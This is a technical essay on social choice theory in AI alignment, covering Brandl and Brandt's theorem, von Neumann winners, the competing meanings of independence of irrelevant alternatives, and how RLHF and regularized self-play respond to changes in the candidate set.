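Adding up the voters' utilities might seem the natural way to combine preferences over lotteries. But a voter's preferences fix their utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so the rule must first put all voters on a common scale. Suppose it gives each voter's best response a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. Brandl and Brandt give an example with two voters:

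| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second voter | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |

The group prefers a to b. If the first voter's utility for b rises to 1/2, b's total becomes 3/2 and the group prefers b to a. The first voter still likes a better than b, so they still prefer whichever lottery over a and b gives a the higher probability. The group's preference has changed even though no voter's preferences over lotteries on a and b have, which violates independence.

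The example shows why strength of preference is a problem. Choices among lotteries over a and b reveal which response a voter prefers but not how strongly. Strength can be inferred only from comparisons with a third response, and the independence condition forbids using those.

Brandl and Brandt's Theorem 1 shows that no other rule avoids this problem. With at least four responses, an anonymous Arrovian rule exists on a rich domain only if every preference in the domain is based on pairwise comparisons. That is, on a suitable scale, φ(a, b) is always 1, 0 or −1, so all strict preferences between responses are equally strong. A voter with such preferences prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when, if one response is drawn independently from each, the voter is more likely to prefer the one from p than the one from q.

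The domain is the set of preferences that voters are allowed to have. It is rich if it meets four conditions:

- Relabelling the responses in a permitted preference gives another permitted preference.
- Voters may be indifferent between everything.
- The exact reverse of every permitted preference is permitted.
- For any permitted preference and any set of up to four responses, some permitted preference compares those responses with each other in the same way and puts another response below them all.

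These conditions do not mention strength of preference, so the restriction to equal strengths comes from the theorem.

Theorem 1 also needs anonymity. Brandl and Brandt give a counterexample with four responses and three voters, whose votes count 2, 3 and 4 times. In some preferences, the top response beats the bottom one with strength 1 + ε, where ε is less than 1/4, and all other strengths are 1. No two opposing groups of voters have equal weight, and the extra ε is too small to reverse any pairwise result. Adding the weighted preferences therefore satisfies Pareto optimality and independence, even though some preferences have unequal strengths and no voter is a dictator.

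### The only rule left

Theorem 2 then identifies the rules. With at least five responses, on any rich domain of pairwise-comparison preferences, every Arrovian rule has the form

f(R) is represented by Σ wᵢ φᵢ, with all wᵢ > 0,

where φᵢ is the function for voter i, with values 1, 0 and −1, and wᵢ is that voter's weight. Anonymity makes the weights equal. The corollary is that an anonymous rule on a rich domain is Arrovian if and only if it adds up the voters' functions with equal weights and the domain contains only pairwise-comparison preferences. Brandl and Brandt call the rule pairwise utilitarianism.

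Each voter adds 1 to the total for a over b if they prefer a, and subtracts 1 if they prefer b. The total is therefore the margin of a over b, and the group prefers lottery p to lottery q when p has a positive expected margin over q. The best lotteries are therefore the von Neumann winners, by definition.

This rule satisfies independence because the margin between two responses depends only on how voters rank those two, and the expected margin between two lotteries over X uses only margins within X. If the delegates change their minds about D, comparisons among lotteries over A, B and C stay the same. The rule also satisfies Pareto optimality because the expected margin is the sum of the voters' individual values φᵢ(p, q), which is positive if none of them is negative and at least one is positive.

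Five responses are necessary for Theorem 2. With four, consider these four voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | c, d, a, b |
| 1 | d, c, a, b |

The margin of a over b is 4, the margin of c over d is 2, and all other margins are zero. Adding one voter for each possible pairwise-comparison preference other than complete indifference leaves the margins unchanged, because the new votes cancel out. But for any two different lotteries, some voter now prefers the first and another prefers the second, so Pareto optimality no longer restricts the result.

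Suppose a rule replaces the margins of 4 and 2 with two equal numbers, for this profile only. No set of three responses contains both of the pairs with these margins, so the collective preferences over lotteries on any three responses are unchanged, and the rule still satisfies independence. But an even chance of a or d beats an even chance of b or c under the true margins and ties with it under the altered ones. With four responses, Arrow's conditions therefore allow rules that do not just add up the votes.

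The group can have preferences that no voter is allowed to have. Suppose one voter prefers a to both b and c and is indifferent between those two, while another is indifferent between a and b and prefers both to c. When their preferences are added, the group prefers a to b and b to c with strength 1, and a to c with strength 2. Brandl and Brandt show that if the group's preferences also had to have equal strengths, no anonymous Arrovian rule would exist. Arrow's conditions require the group's preferences to vary in strength with the sizes of majorities, even though they don't allow individual preferences to vary in strength.

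If voters and the group must instead maximize expected utility, anonymous Arrovian rules on rich domains exist only if each voter sorts the responses into at most two classes. With at least four responses, approval voting is then the only such rule. It ranks responses by how many voters approve of them. The two-class condition would fit annotators who give each response a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but not annotators who rank three responses from best to worst.

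### What the theorem assumes about voters

Pairwise-comparison preferences can be hard to accept when some responses are much worse than others. Suppose a voter with these preferences ranks A first, B second and C last, and A is only slightly better than B while C is dangerous. The voter prefers a 51 percent chance of A and a 49 percent chance of C to getting B for certain, because the lottery's outcome is more likely to be better than B than worse.

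The same issue can affect the von Neumann winner. Suppose the electorate consists of three groups of equal size:

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | a, b, m, c |
| 1/3 | b, c, m, a |
| 1/3 | c, a, m, b |

The responses a, b and c form a cycle with equal margins, and each beats m by two votes to one. The von Neumann winner is therefore a lottery that gives a, b and c equal chances, so each voter has a 1/3 chance of getting their last choice. If voters think their first three responses are about equally good and the last one is harmful, they would all prefer m for certain to this lottery.

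This does not contradict the theorem, because such voters do not have pairwise-comparison preferences. Their ballots would be the same if they did, so a developer who trains towards the von Neumann winner needs a reason other than the votes to believe that no response is far worse than the rest, or must remove harmful responses first.

In the budget example, the lottery can also represent dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities. Brandl and Brandt point out that their assumptions then leave out diminishing returns, where each additional amount spent on a department is worth less, and cases where spending in one department affects how useful spending in another is.

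### One voter can have a cycle

Even if a voter ranks the responses consistently, pairwise-comparison preferences over lotteries can form a cycle. This is the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, named after two mathematicians who described it in 1959. Take one of the 25 delegates who rank A, B, C, D, and consider three lotteries that Brandl and Brandt use:

- p chooses C for certain.
- q is 2/5 A + 3/5 D.
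- r is 3/5 B + 2/5 D.

The delegate prefers p to q because p gives the better proposal 60 percent of the time (when q yields D). The delegate narrowly prefers q to r because q gives the better proposal 40 percent of the time (when it yields A) and the worse one 36 percent of the time (when it yields D and r yields B, with probability 3/5 × 3/5). Otherwise both yield D. The delegate prefers r to p because r gives the better proposal 60 percent of the time (when it yields B), and this completes the cycle.

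When there are at least four responses, a rich domain includes a strict ranking of four of them. Theorem 1 requires a voter with that ranking to extend it to lotteries by pairwise comparisons, and the extension contains this cycle. A rich domain therefore has no anonymous Arrovian rule in this case if voters' preferences over lotteries must be transitive.

A standard objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. A trader could offer the delegate q in exchange for r, then p for q, then r for p, charging a small fee each time, and the delegate would end up with the original lottery and less money. Brandl and Brandt reply that the trader lets the delegate choose between only two lotteries at a time. If all mixtures of the three were available, the delegate could choose 1/11 p + 5/11 q + 5/11 r, which ties with each of them, and would have no reason to trade.

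This reply works when someone chooses once from a full set of mixtures, as a developer does when selecting a policy. It does not protect someone who receives a series of separate offers and accepts each improvement without looking ahead. Brandl and Brandt also cite Fishburn's objection that the money pump argument relies on transitive preferences for money to criticize intransitive ones. Their main defence is that transitivity is unnecessary for consistent choice and makes fair collective choice impossible.

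Philosophers have also questioned whether an individual's preferences must be transitive. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that some intransitive preferences are rational because the value of a difference between two options need not be proportional to its size.

### Do people have such preferences?

In some situations, preferring the likely winner is sensible. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) describes a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio performs best. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B yields $3 million for certain. Portfolio C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. A broker who wants the reward should therefore have cyclic pairwise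 preferences.

To test whether people choose in cycles without such a reward, Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 students to choose between gambles for real money. The gambles came in 11 sets of three, each gamble had three equally likely prizes, and students saw each pair twice. One set contained a moderate gamble that paid £15, £15 or £3, a safe one that always paid £10, and a risky one that paid £27, £5 or £5. In that set, 59 percent of the choice patterns were cycles. The share was 26.5 percent across ten of the sets and 6 percent in the other, which was a control.

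Brandl and Brandt cite this experiment as significant evidence for pairwise-comparison preferences, but most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one those preferences predict. Someone who prefers whichever gamble is more likely to pay more would choose the moderate gamble over the safe one, the safe one over the risky one, and the risky one over the moderate one. Cycles made up 26 percent of the patterns, with 7 percent in this direction and 19 percent in the opposite one. Butler and Pogrebna attribute the difference to the gambles' expected values, since they designed the risky ones to pay slightly more on average. The experiment therefore supports cyclic preferences much better than it supports the specific preferences that Theorem 1 requires.

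Some apparent cycles could be mistakes. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated questions to estimate how often participants chose something they did not really prefer. After allowing for these errors, he found convincing evidence of cycles in 3 of the 11 sets, all in the opposite direction to the one the likely-winner model predicts. In the set described above, 26 students showed the opposite cycle both times and none showed the likely-winner cycle both times. He concluded that the data refute the likely-winner model as a description of how people choose. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence for cycles, and that the original study had not predicted a particular direction.

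A later experiment, reported in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021), used four of the original sets and presented each choice to the same 22 people 60 times. Most participants' results were consistent with transitivity, but 7 showed significant evidence of cycles at least part of the time. One participant followed the likely-winner cycle without exception in the last 8 of 30 sessions. A few people may therefore choose as the theorem assumes, but most do not.

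Butler and Pogrebna found a further problem for the framework when they also asked the students to rank all three gambles in each set. In the set with the £10 certainty, students chose the risky gamble over the safe one 129 times out of 200, but in 97 of those cases they ranked the safe one higher when the moderate gamble was included. Random errors alone do not explain such a large shift in one direction. No fixed preference relation, with or without cycles, can describe someone whose preference between two gambles depends on whether a third is available.

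These experiments used gambles for money, so they are only indirect evidence about lotteries over written answers. Annotators usually compare two finished answers and never say which of two lotteries they would prefer. One can still compute the von Neumann winner from their votes and use the results about adding and removing responses, because both depend only on the margins. The theorem adds a justification based on the voters' own preferences over lotteries, but this justification is weaker if voters do not compare lotteries the way the theorem assumes.

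### A stronger independence condition that no rule meets

Brandl and Brandt's independence condition applies to the sets Δ(X), each of which contains all lotteries over some subset X of responses. A stronger condition would require that, for any convex set of lotteries, the group's preferences over the set depend only on the voters' preferences over it. Pairwise utilitarianism violates this stronger condition.

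An example with three voters shows why. Let q be the lottery 0.6 a + 0.4 c, and suppose the group compares q with b.

| | Two voters rank | One voter ranks | Expected margin of q over b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | a, b, c | b, a, c | 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 |
| Second profile | a, c, b | b, a, c | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 |

In both profiles, two voters prefer q to b and one prefers b to q. The voters' preferences over mixtures of b and q are also the same in both profiles, because each voter wants as much as possible of whichever one they prefer. But the group prefers b in the first profile and q in the second. The two voters who rank a, b, c like q only slightly better than b, because it gives them something worse than b 40 percent of the time, whereas q always gives them something better when b is their last choice.

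Any rule that met the stronger condition would also meet the original one. With at least five responses, pairwise utilitarianism is the only anonymous rule that meets the original condition on a rich domain, and it fails the stronger one, so requiring the stronger condition would turn the theorem into an impossibility result. Brandl and Brandt consider the stronger condition too demanding because it makes no use of the fact that lotteries are built from responses. The original condition covers every case in which the available lotteries change only because responses are added or removed. It does not cover, for example, a cap of one half on each response's probability, which limits the lotteries without removing any response.

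A simple majority vote between the two lotteries would meet the stronger condition, because it counts only how many voters prefer each. It would also treat voters equally and satisfy Pareto optimality, but it may leave no best lottery. Suppose three voters have the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, and compare lotteries by pairwise comparisons. Then every lottery loses to some other by two votes to one. Even the equal mixture of a, b and c loses to 0.3 a + 0.5 b + 0.2 c, which the first two voters prefer.

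## What "independence of irrelevant alternatives" does and does not guarantee

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for several different conditions, so two papers on language models make opposite claims about it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that RLHF is flawed because it violates the condition, while *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that RLHF is flawed because it assumes the condition. Each claim is correct under its own paper's definition.

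### What each condition compares

Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and lets the votes change, both in its original form and in Brandl and Brandt's version for lotteries.

Contraction consistency keeps the votes fixed and removes options: a choice that is still available must still be chosen.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition on probabilities in 1959. For any two options x and y, and any two sets S and T that contain both,

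P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from T) / P(y from T).

Regularity is weaker than Luce's condition and requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. Luce's condition implies regularity because, if all the ratios stay the same, a new option multiplies all the old probabilities by one common factor, which cannot be more than 1.

The von Neumann winner satisfies contraction consistency, and the collective preference behind it satisfies Arrow's condition. But the winner violates Luce's condition and regularity.

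The budget example shows how little Arrow's condition implies about probabilities. Suppose five of the 20 delegates who rank B, A, C, D switch to B, C, A, D. The margin of C over A rises from 10 to 20, and the von Neumann winner becomes

1/7 A + 2/7 B + 4/7 C.

No delegate has changed their mind about B and C, and the group still prefers B to C by 10 votes, as Arrow's condition requires. But B's probability was a quarter of C's and is now half of C's. The condition determines only which of the two the group prefers, not their probabilities. C has the larger probability in both cases, although it loses to B.

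C's probability falls from 67 to 57 percent, although five delegates moved C up and nobody moved it down. A monotonic rule never lowers an option's probability when some voters move it up and nobody moves it down. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Borda count is monotonic and maximal lotteries are not.

Adding proposal A to B, C and D shows that the von Neumann winner can violate both regularity and Luce's condition. Without A, the winner is 0.8 B + 0.1 C + 0.1 D. Adding A raises C's probability from 0.1 to 2/3, which violates regularity, just as adding E raised A's probability earlier. It also changes the ratio of B to C from 8:1 to 1:4, which violates Luce's condition.

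Any rule that follows the majority when there are only two options also violates regularity. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The rule gives the loser of each pair probability zero when only that pair is available. Each response loses to one of the others, so regularity would require all three to have probability zero when all are available. This is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. The rule also violates Luce's condition, which implies regularity.

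A rule can satisfy regularity if it gives up majority rule. Random dictatorship, which picks the favourite of a randomly chosen voter, is an example, because a voter whose favourite is x in a large set also has x as their favourite in any smaller set that contains it. However, Kim and colleagues point out that no method can compute random dictatorship from pairwise win rates alone. Suppose half of the voters rank a, b, c and the rest rank c, b, a. Then suppose instead that half rank b, a, c and the rest rank c, a, b. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both cases, but random dictatorship picks a or c with equal probability in the first case and b or c with equal probability in the second.

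### Arrow's example and the two Borda rules

Arrow himself helped to blur the difference between his condition and consistency across candidate sets. In his 1951 book, he illustrated the condition with three voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 1 | z, w, x, y |

In a Borda count, a candidate gets four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last. Here x wins with 10 points, ahead of z with 8. If y withdraws and the candidates ranked below y move up, x and z tie. Arrow thought x should still win, especially since every voter prefers x to y.

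But in this example only the set of candidates changes, not any voter's preferences, so the example has no bearing on Arrow's condition, which compares two sets of preferences over the same candidates. The economist Charles Plott and the philosopher Bengt Hansson both noticed this. In 1973 Paramesh Ray set out how Arrow's condition relates to similarly named conditions in economics and psychology.

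Amartya Sen later distinguished two versions of the Borda count, each of which satisfies one of the two requirements and violates the other. The broad version computes the scores once, over all the options, and keeps them when some options are unavailable. The narrow version recomputes the scores using only the options that remain.

Under the broad rule, x still leads z by 10 to 8 after y withdraws. The rule always chooses the available option with the highest fixed score, so it satisfies contraction consistency, but it violates Arrow's condition. If the two voters who rank x first swap y and z, z rises to 10 points and ties with x, although nobody has changed how they rank x against z.

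The narrow rule ignores votes about absent options, so it satisfies Arrow's condition as applied to choices, which requires the choice from a set to depend only on preferences over that set. But it violates contraction consistency. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, it chooses red from red, green and blue, but blue from red and blue. It also violates expansion consistency, because blue beats red alone and green alone but doesn't win when all three are available.

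The von Neumann winner uses only the votes on the responses in the candidate set, like the narrow rule, and always chooses the best available option under one fixed preference relation, like the broad rule. This is possible because that relation may contain cycles and the options are lotteries. A rule that chose single responses by majority could not satisfy contraction consistency when a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Whichever response it chose from the three, contraction consistency would require it to choose that response again from a pair in which it loses.

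With lotteries, the rule can choose a mixture of a, b and c. Contraction consistency applies only if the old winner is still available. Removing one of the three makes that mixture unavailable, so the condition does not restrict the choice from the remaining pair. Luce's condition and regularity restrict the choice even when the old winner is unavailable.

### Reward fitting as a Borda count

RLHF is sensitive to the candidate set because fitting unrestricted rewards to unlimited pairwise votes ranks responses by their Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for pairs drawn uniformly at random. The paper studies hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's judgments but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is.

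The proof compares predicted and actual win rates. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If no penalty on large rewards is used, the derivative of the fitting loss is zero when, for every response y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, if both averages count a comparison of y with itself as a tie. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the order is the same when the fitting penalizes large rewards. Halpern and colleagues note that if developers draw some responses for comparison more often than others, the averages use those frequencies as weights.

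Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings of the candidates. Adding a candidate that a person ranks between two responses widens the gap between their percentiles in that person's ranking.

That is how green changes the result in the colour example. With green present, the two people who rank red first put it two places above blue, and the other three put it one place below. So red gains four points on blue from the first group and loses three from the second. Without green, each person's ranking separates red and blue by one point, and blue wins three to two.

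When rewards are fitted to these exact vote shares for all three colours, red's reward is about 0.31 higher than blue's, so the model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue. The true share is 40 percent. If the data contain only red and blue, blue's reward is about 0.41 higher and the prediction is correct.

The violation of Arrow's condition also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues extend this known weakness of the Borda count to reward learning. If the three people who rank blue first falsely put green above red, red falls from 7 wins to 4 and blue ranks first with 6, even though their ballots still put blue above red.

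### Three colours and two training methods

*Jackpot!* also tests whether trained language models behave as this theory predicts. The researchers used copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model from Google, and one kind of prompt, which asks for the model's favourite colour. To simulate annotators, they repeatedly drew two colours and a person at random and recorded which colour that person preferred. Each dataset had 2,048 comparisons.

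They trained one copy by RLHF, using a reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. They trained another by self-play, in which the model generates several answers and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others, taken directly from the dataset. Neither method penalized moving away from the original model, which brings both runs closer to the simple theory.

When the data and prompt included only red and blue, both methods produced a model that almost always answered blue. When the researchers added green, the RLHF model answered red with probability close to 1, while the self-play model kept answering blue. They concluded that maximal lottery methods satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives and RLHF does not.

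The experiment supports the claim about RLHF, since a single violation is enough, but it is much weaker evidence for the general claim about maximal lotteries. Three of the five people rank blue first, so blue is a Condorcet winner with or without green, and any rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner would have passed this test. A theorem in Grofman's *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* states that when a Condorcet winner exists, any voting scheme that always selects it satisfies a version of independence for choices.

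Another population in the same paper gives a different result. According to the caption of the plotted results, it has three equally common rankings:

| Share of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | red, green, blue |
| 1/3 | green, blue, red |
| 1/3 | blue, red, green |

Red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, each by two to one. (An earlier table in the paper reverses the cycle, but the argument is the same with red and blue exchanged.) The self-play model gave each colour a probability of about 33 percent, which matches the von Neumann winner. The RLHF model chose one colour almost every time (green in that run), although all three have equal Borda counts.

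The paper does not report a run of this population without green, but the votes determine the target. Blue beats red two to one, so without green the von Neumann winner is blue alone. Adding green moves red's probability from 0 to 1/3 and blue's from 1 to 1/3, although nobody has changed their preference between red and blue. Someone who controls the candidate set and wants red could therefore gain by adding green.

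This conflicts with the paper's Definition 4, which says that a rule satisfies independence if its choice between a and b depends only on how each person ranks a against b. The definition compares two sets of preferences over the same options, so a strict test must keep green available. Suppose everyone in the first group swaps green and blue, making their ranking red, blue, green, while the other two groups stay the same. Everyone ranks red against blue as before, but blue now beats both other colours by two to one. The von Neumann winner changes from a one-third chance of each colour to blue alone.

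The definition applies to rules that choose a single winner, and every such rule that always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists also fails it, so the failure is not specific to the lottery. If such a rule chooses red from the cycle, the same swap makes it choose blue. If it chooses blue or green, a corresponding swap in another group makes it choose the colour that beats its original choice.

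Brandl and Brandt's theorem, which the paper cites in support, is unaffected. The theorem requires the collective preference over red-blue lotteries to stay the same. In both populations, the group prefers blue to red, and prefers any red-blue lottery with more blue to one with less. Whether red appears in the best lottery over all three colours also depends on the votes about green.

The paper partly makes this distinction. Its main text says that maximal lotteries satisfy independence "in a probabilistic sense", and an appendix correctly states Brandl and Brandt's condition as one on collective preferences over lotteries. Another appendix warns that different fields use the name for very different properties, refers readers to Ray, and explains why the paper appears to contradict Xu and colleagues.

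### When satisfying Luce's condition is the problem

Xu and colleagues use Luce's condition. If a person chooses from several responses at once, the standard reward model predicts that

P(y from S) = e^(r(y)) / (sum of e^(r(z)) over all z in S).

This formula is a softmax. The ratio of two responses' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their rewards, so no other response affects it.

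People's choices do not follow this pattern when some responses mean nearly the same thing. Suppose the responses "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. With only "dog" and "cat", each gets half of the choices, so the model assigns them equal rewards. If "feline" is added with the same reward, the model predicts that each response gets one third. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would split their half between "cat" and "feline".

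The mismatch can reverse the order of the fitted rewards. Suppose 60 percent of people like one type of response, 40 percent like another, and people choose at random between responses of the type they like. If they see two responses of the more popular type and one of the other, the popular ones get 30 percent each and the other gets 40 percent, so the fitted reward is higher for the less popular type, by ln(4/3). If they see one response of each type, the split is 60 to 40, and the more popular type gets the higher reward.

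Xu and colleagues prove a general version for two types of people. Let ζ be the probability that the base model produces a response of the type that most people prefer. If each comparison contains k ≥ 3 responses sampled from the base model, training fails when the share of people who prefer that type is below

(ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

The threshold is the popular type's average share of the responses in comparisons that include both types. If the share of people who prefer the popular type is below this threshold, a policy trained on unlimited data produces only the less popular type. For example, if the base model produces the popular type 80 percent of the time and each comparison has four responses, the threshold is 66 percent, so a type that 60 percent of people prefer disappears. With two responses per comparison, the threshold is always 50 percent, so the majority's type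 does not disappear for this reason.

They also tested this on the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 longer, more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that favoured a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. They then trained reward models, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, on 800 comparisons.

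When each training comparison contained one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model correctly predicted about 70 percent of the choices in new pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher. When each comparison contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50 percent and the model tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. Simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, averaging about 23 percent each, less than the 30 percent for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

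The reported results come from one prompt and use a language model as the annotators, although Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results. They also say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual procedure, which fits rewards to pairs of responses and then trains the policy to maximize reward. But it can cause serious errors with pairs when the training method treats a policy's probabilities as the rewards.

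One such method, inclusive learning, is meant to match the variety of people's preferences. Suppose 60 percent prefer one type of response and 40 percent the other. The method gives each response of the popular type 1.5 times the probability of each response of the other type. If there are ten responses of each type, the popular type gets 60 percent in total, as intended, but if there are 100 of the other type, the popular type gets 15/115, or 13 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that this would favour long answers, because there are more ways to paraphrase them.

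Luce's condition is unsuitable when responses can be near-duplicates, so the von Neumann winner's failure to satisfy it is not a flaw in such cases. In the earlier case where three versions of proposal C get probability 2/9 each, A's probability is the same as when there was only one version, but the ratio of A to any one version is now 3:4, while the ratio of A to C was 1:4.

The *Jackpot!* appendix combines these two ideas. Its first formula for the pet example requires the ratio of "dog" to "cat" to equal the ratio of "dog" to "cat" and "feline" together after "feline" is added. This is sensible for synonyms, and composition consistency guarantees it for exact clones. The general formula that follows is Luce's and compares single responses. The appendix connects the condition to composition consistency, but the connection holds only for the version that groups synonyms.

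The two claims about RLHF are therefore compatible. With a fixed reward model, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_base(y) e^(βr(y)),

where π_base is the model before training and β controls how strongly training favours high rewards. Halpern and colleagues use this standard formula to describe the trained policy. If a developer blocks one response and rescales the rest, their ratios stay the same, as Luce's condition requires. But if the developer fits the reward again without the blocked response, the rewards themselves can change.

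The colour example shows the difference between blocking a response and refitting the reward without it. With a uniform π_base and β = 1, the rewards fitted to all three colours give a policy of 51 percent red, 38 percent blue and 11 percent green. Blocking green without refitting gives 58 percent red and 42 percent blue, which preserves the ratio of red to blue. Refitting on red and blue alone gives 40 percent red and 60 percent blue. *Jackpot!* studies what happens when the reward is refitted, while Xu and colleagues study the choice model with its rewards held fixed.

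### The conditions side by side

In the table, the Borda count gives all the probability to the response with the highest score. "Narrow" means the scores are recomputed for each candidate set, and "broad" means they come from a fixed larger pool.

| Condition | Von Neumann winner | Borda count | Softmax over a fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's condition for choices: only votes on the available responses matter | Yes | Narrow yes, broad no | No, if votes on other responses affected the reward |
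| Contraction consistency | Yes | Narrow no, broad yes | Yes, but trivially |
| Expansion consistency | Yes | Narrow no, broad yes | Yes, but trivially |
| Luce's condition | No | Narrow no, broad yes | Yes |
| Regularity | No | Narrow no, broad yes | Yes |

The softmax satisfies contraction and expansion trivially. It gives every available response positive probability, so its lotteries over two different sets are never the same, and neither condition ever applies. The broad Borda count satisfies Luce's condition in the sense that removing responses never reverses the order of two that remain, although the ratio of their probabilities is undefined when both are zero.

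## Winners that are trained or computed from samples

A developer would need votes on every pair of possible answers to a prompt to find the exact von Neumann winner among them. There are far too many pairs, so practical methods approximate the winner. Most also replace the voters with a preference model trained to estimate P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a random person prefers y to y′.

### Training with a penalty

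Munos and colleagues train a policy π to win comparisons, but penalize it for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. Against an opponent ρ, the policy π scores

P(π ≻ ρ) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(ρ, π_ref).

KL(π, π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The parameter τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium, which Tiapkin and colleagues call the regularized von Neumann winner.

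To find its form, fix the opponent ρ. The best reply maximizes

Σ π(y) [P(y ≻ ρ) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so P(y ≻ ρ) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every y. At the equilibrium ρ is π itself, and therefore

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition in terms of log-probabilities. It looks like the RLHF formula, except that the reward is the win rate against the policy itself.

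The exponential is never zero, so the equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, as *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) also notes. Removing any of these responses therefore changes the equilibrium, even if only slightly, because the removed response's probability must go to the others.

Suppose two thirds of people prefer blue to red, the reference policy is uniform and τ is 0.1. Blue's win rate is 1/6 higher than red's against either colour, so the policy makes blue e^(1/0.6), or 5.3, times as likely as red, which gives blue 84 percent and red 16 percent. The exact winner is blue alone. If green is added and it beats blue two to one but loses to red two to one, the three colours form a symmetric cycle and each gets a third of the probability.

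### How far the penalty limits the change

For any two responses a and b,

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (P(a ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π))/τ.

Two win rates differ by at most 1, so the log-ratio stays within 1/τ of its value under the reference policy. Changing the candidate set can therefore shift the log-ratio by at most 2/τ, provided the ratio of a to b under the reference policy stays the same.

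This limit is very loose. With τ = 0.1, it allows the ratio to change by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their experiments. At that setting, red's probability in the example would rise from about one in a billion to one third when green joined, almost the same jump as for the exact winner.

A more useful limit depends on the newcomer's own probability. Let q be the equilibrium with the newcomer x, let s be the probability of x under q, and let r be q conditioned on the old responses. Let π be the equilibrium without x. Comparing the two equilibrium formulas gives, for every old response y,

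log(r(y)/π(y)) = constant + [P(y ≻ r) − P(y ≻ π) + s(P(y ≻ x) − P(y ≻ r))]/τ.

Multiply both sides by r(y) − π(y) and add up over y. The left side becomes KL(r, π) + KL(π, r). By Pinsker's inequality this is at least 4d², where d is the total variation distance, the share of probability that one would have to move to turn r into π. On the right, the terms without s cancel, because P(r ≻ π) and P(π ≻ r) add up to 1, and the rest is at most 2sd/τ. Hence

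d ≤ s/(2τ).

With τ = 0.1, an added response that gets 1 percent of the probability can shift at most 5 percent among the old responses. The exact winner has no such limit. When proposal E was added to the budget example, E's share fell as its majority over C grew. In a large enough electorate, E's share can fall towards zero while A's rises towards 1.

The same bound applies to removals. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.008, proposal D in the original budget example would have a probability below one in 10^17, so withdrawing it would make no noticeable difference.

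The penalty also reduces displacement caused by tiny margins. In the earlier example with 10,000 voters, adding x moved c from probability 1 to zero, although no margin exceeded 30 votes. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, every response would stay within about 3 percent of an equal share both before and after x arrived, because the policy hardly responds to votes this close.

### Copies, ties and nearly transitive preferences

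Exact copies can change the regularized winner. If a developer starts with blue and red, adds a copy of red, and keeps the reference policy uniform over all three responses, blue's probability falls from 84 to 73 percent, because red and its copy together have two thirds of the reference probability. If the reference policy splits red's original half between red and its copy, blue stays at 84 percent. A language model that can phrase an answer in many ways already splits the answer's probability among those wordings, so the answer's share of the winner depends on how often the model gives it in any wording.

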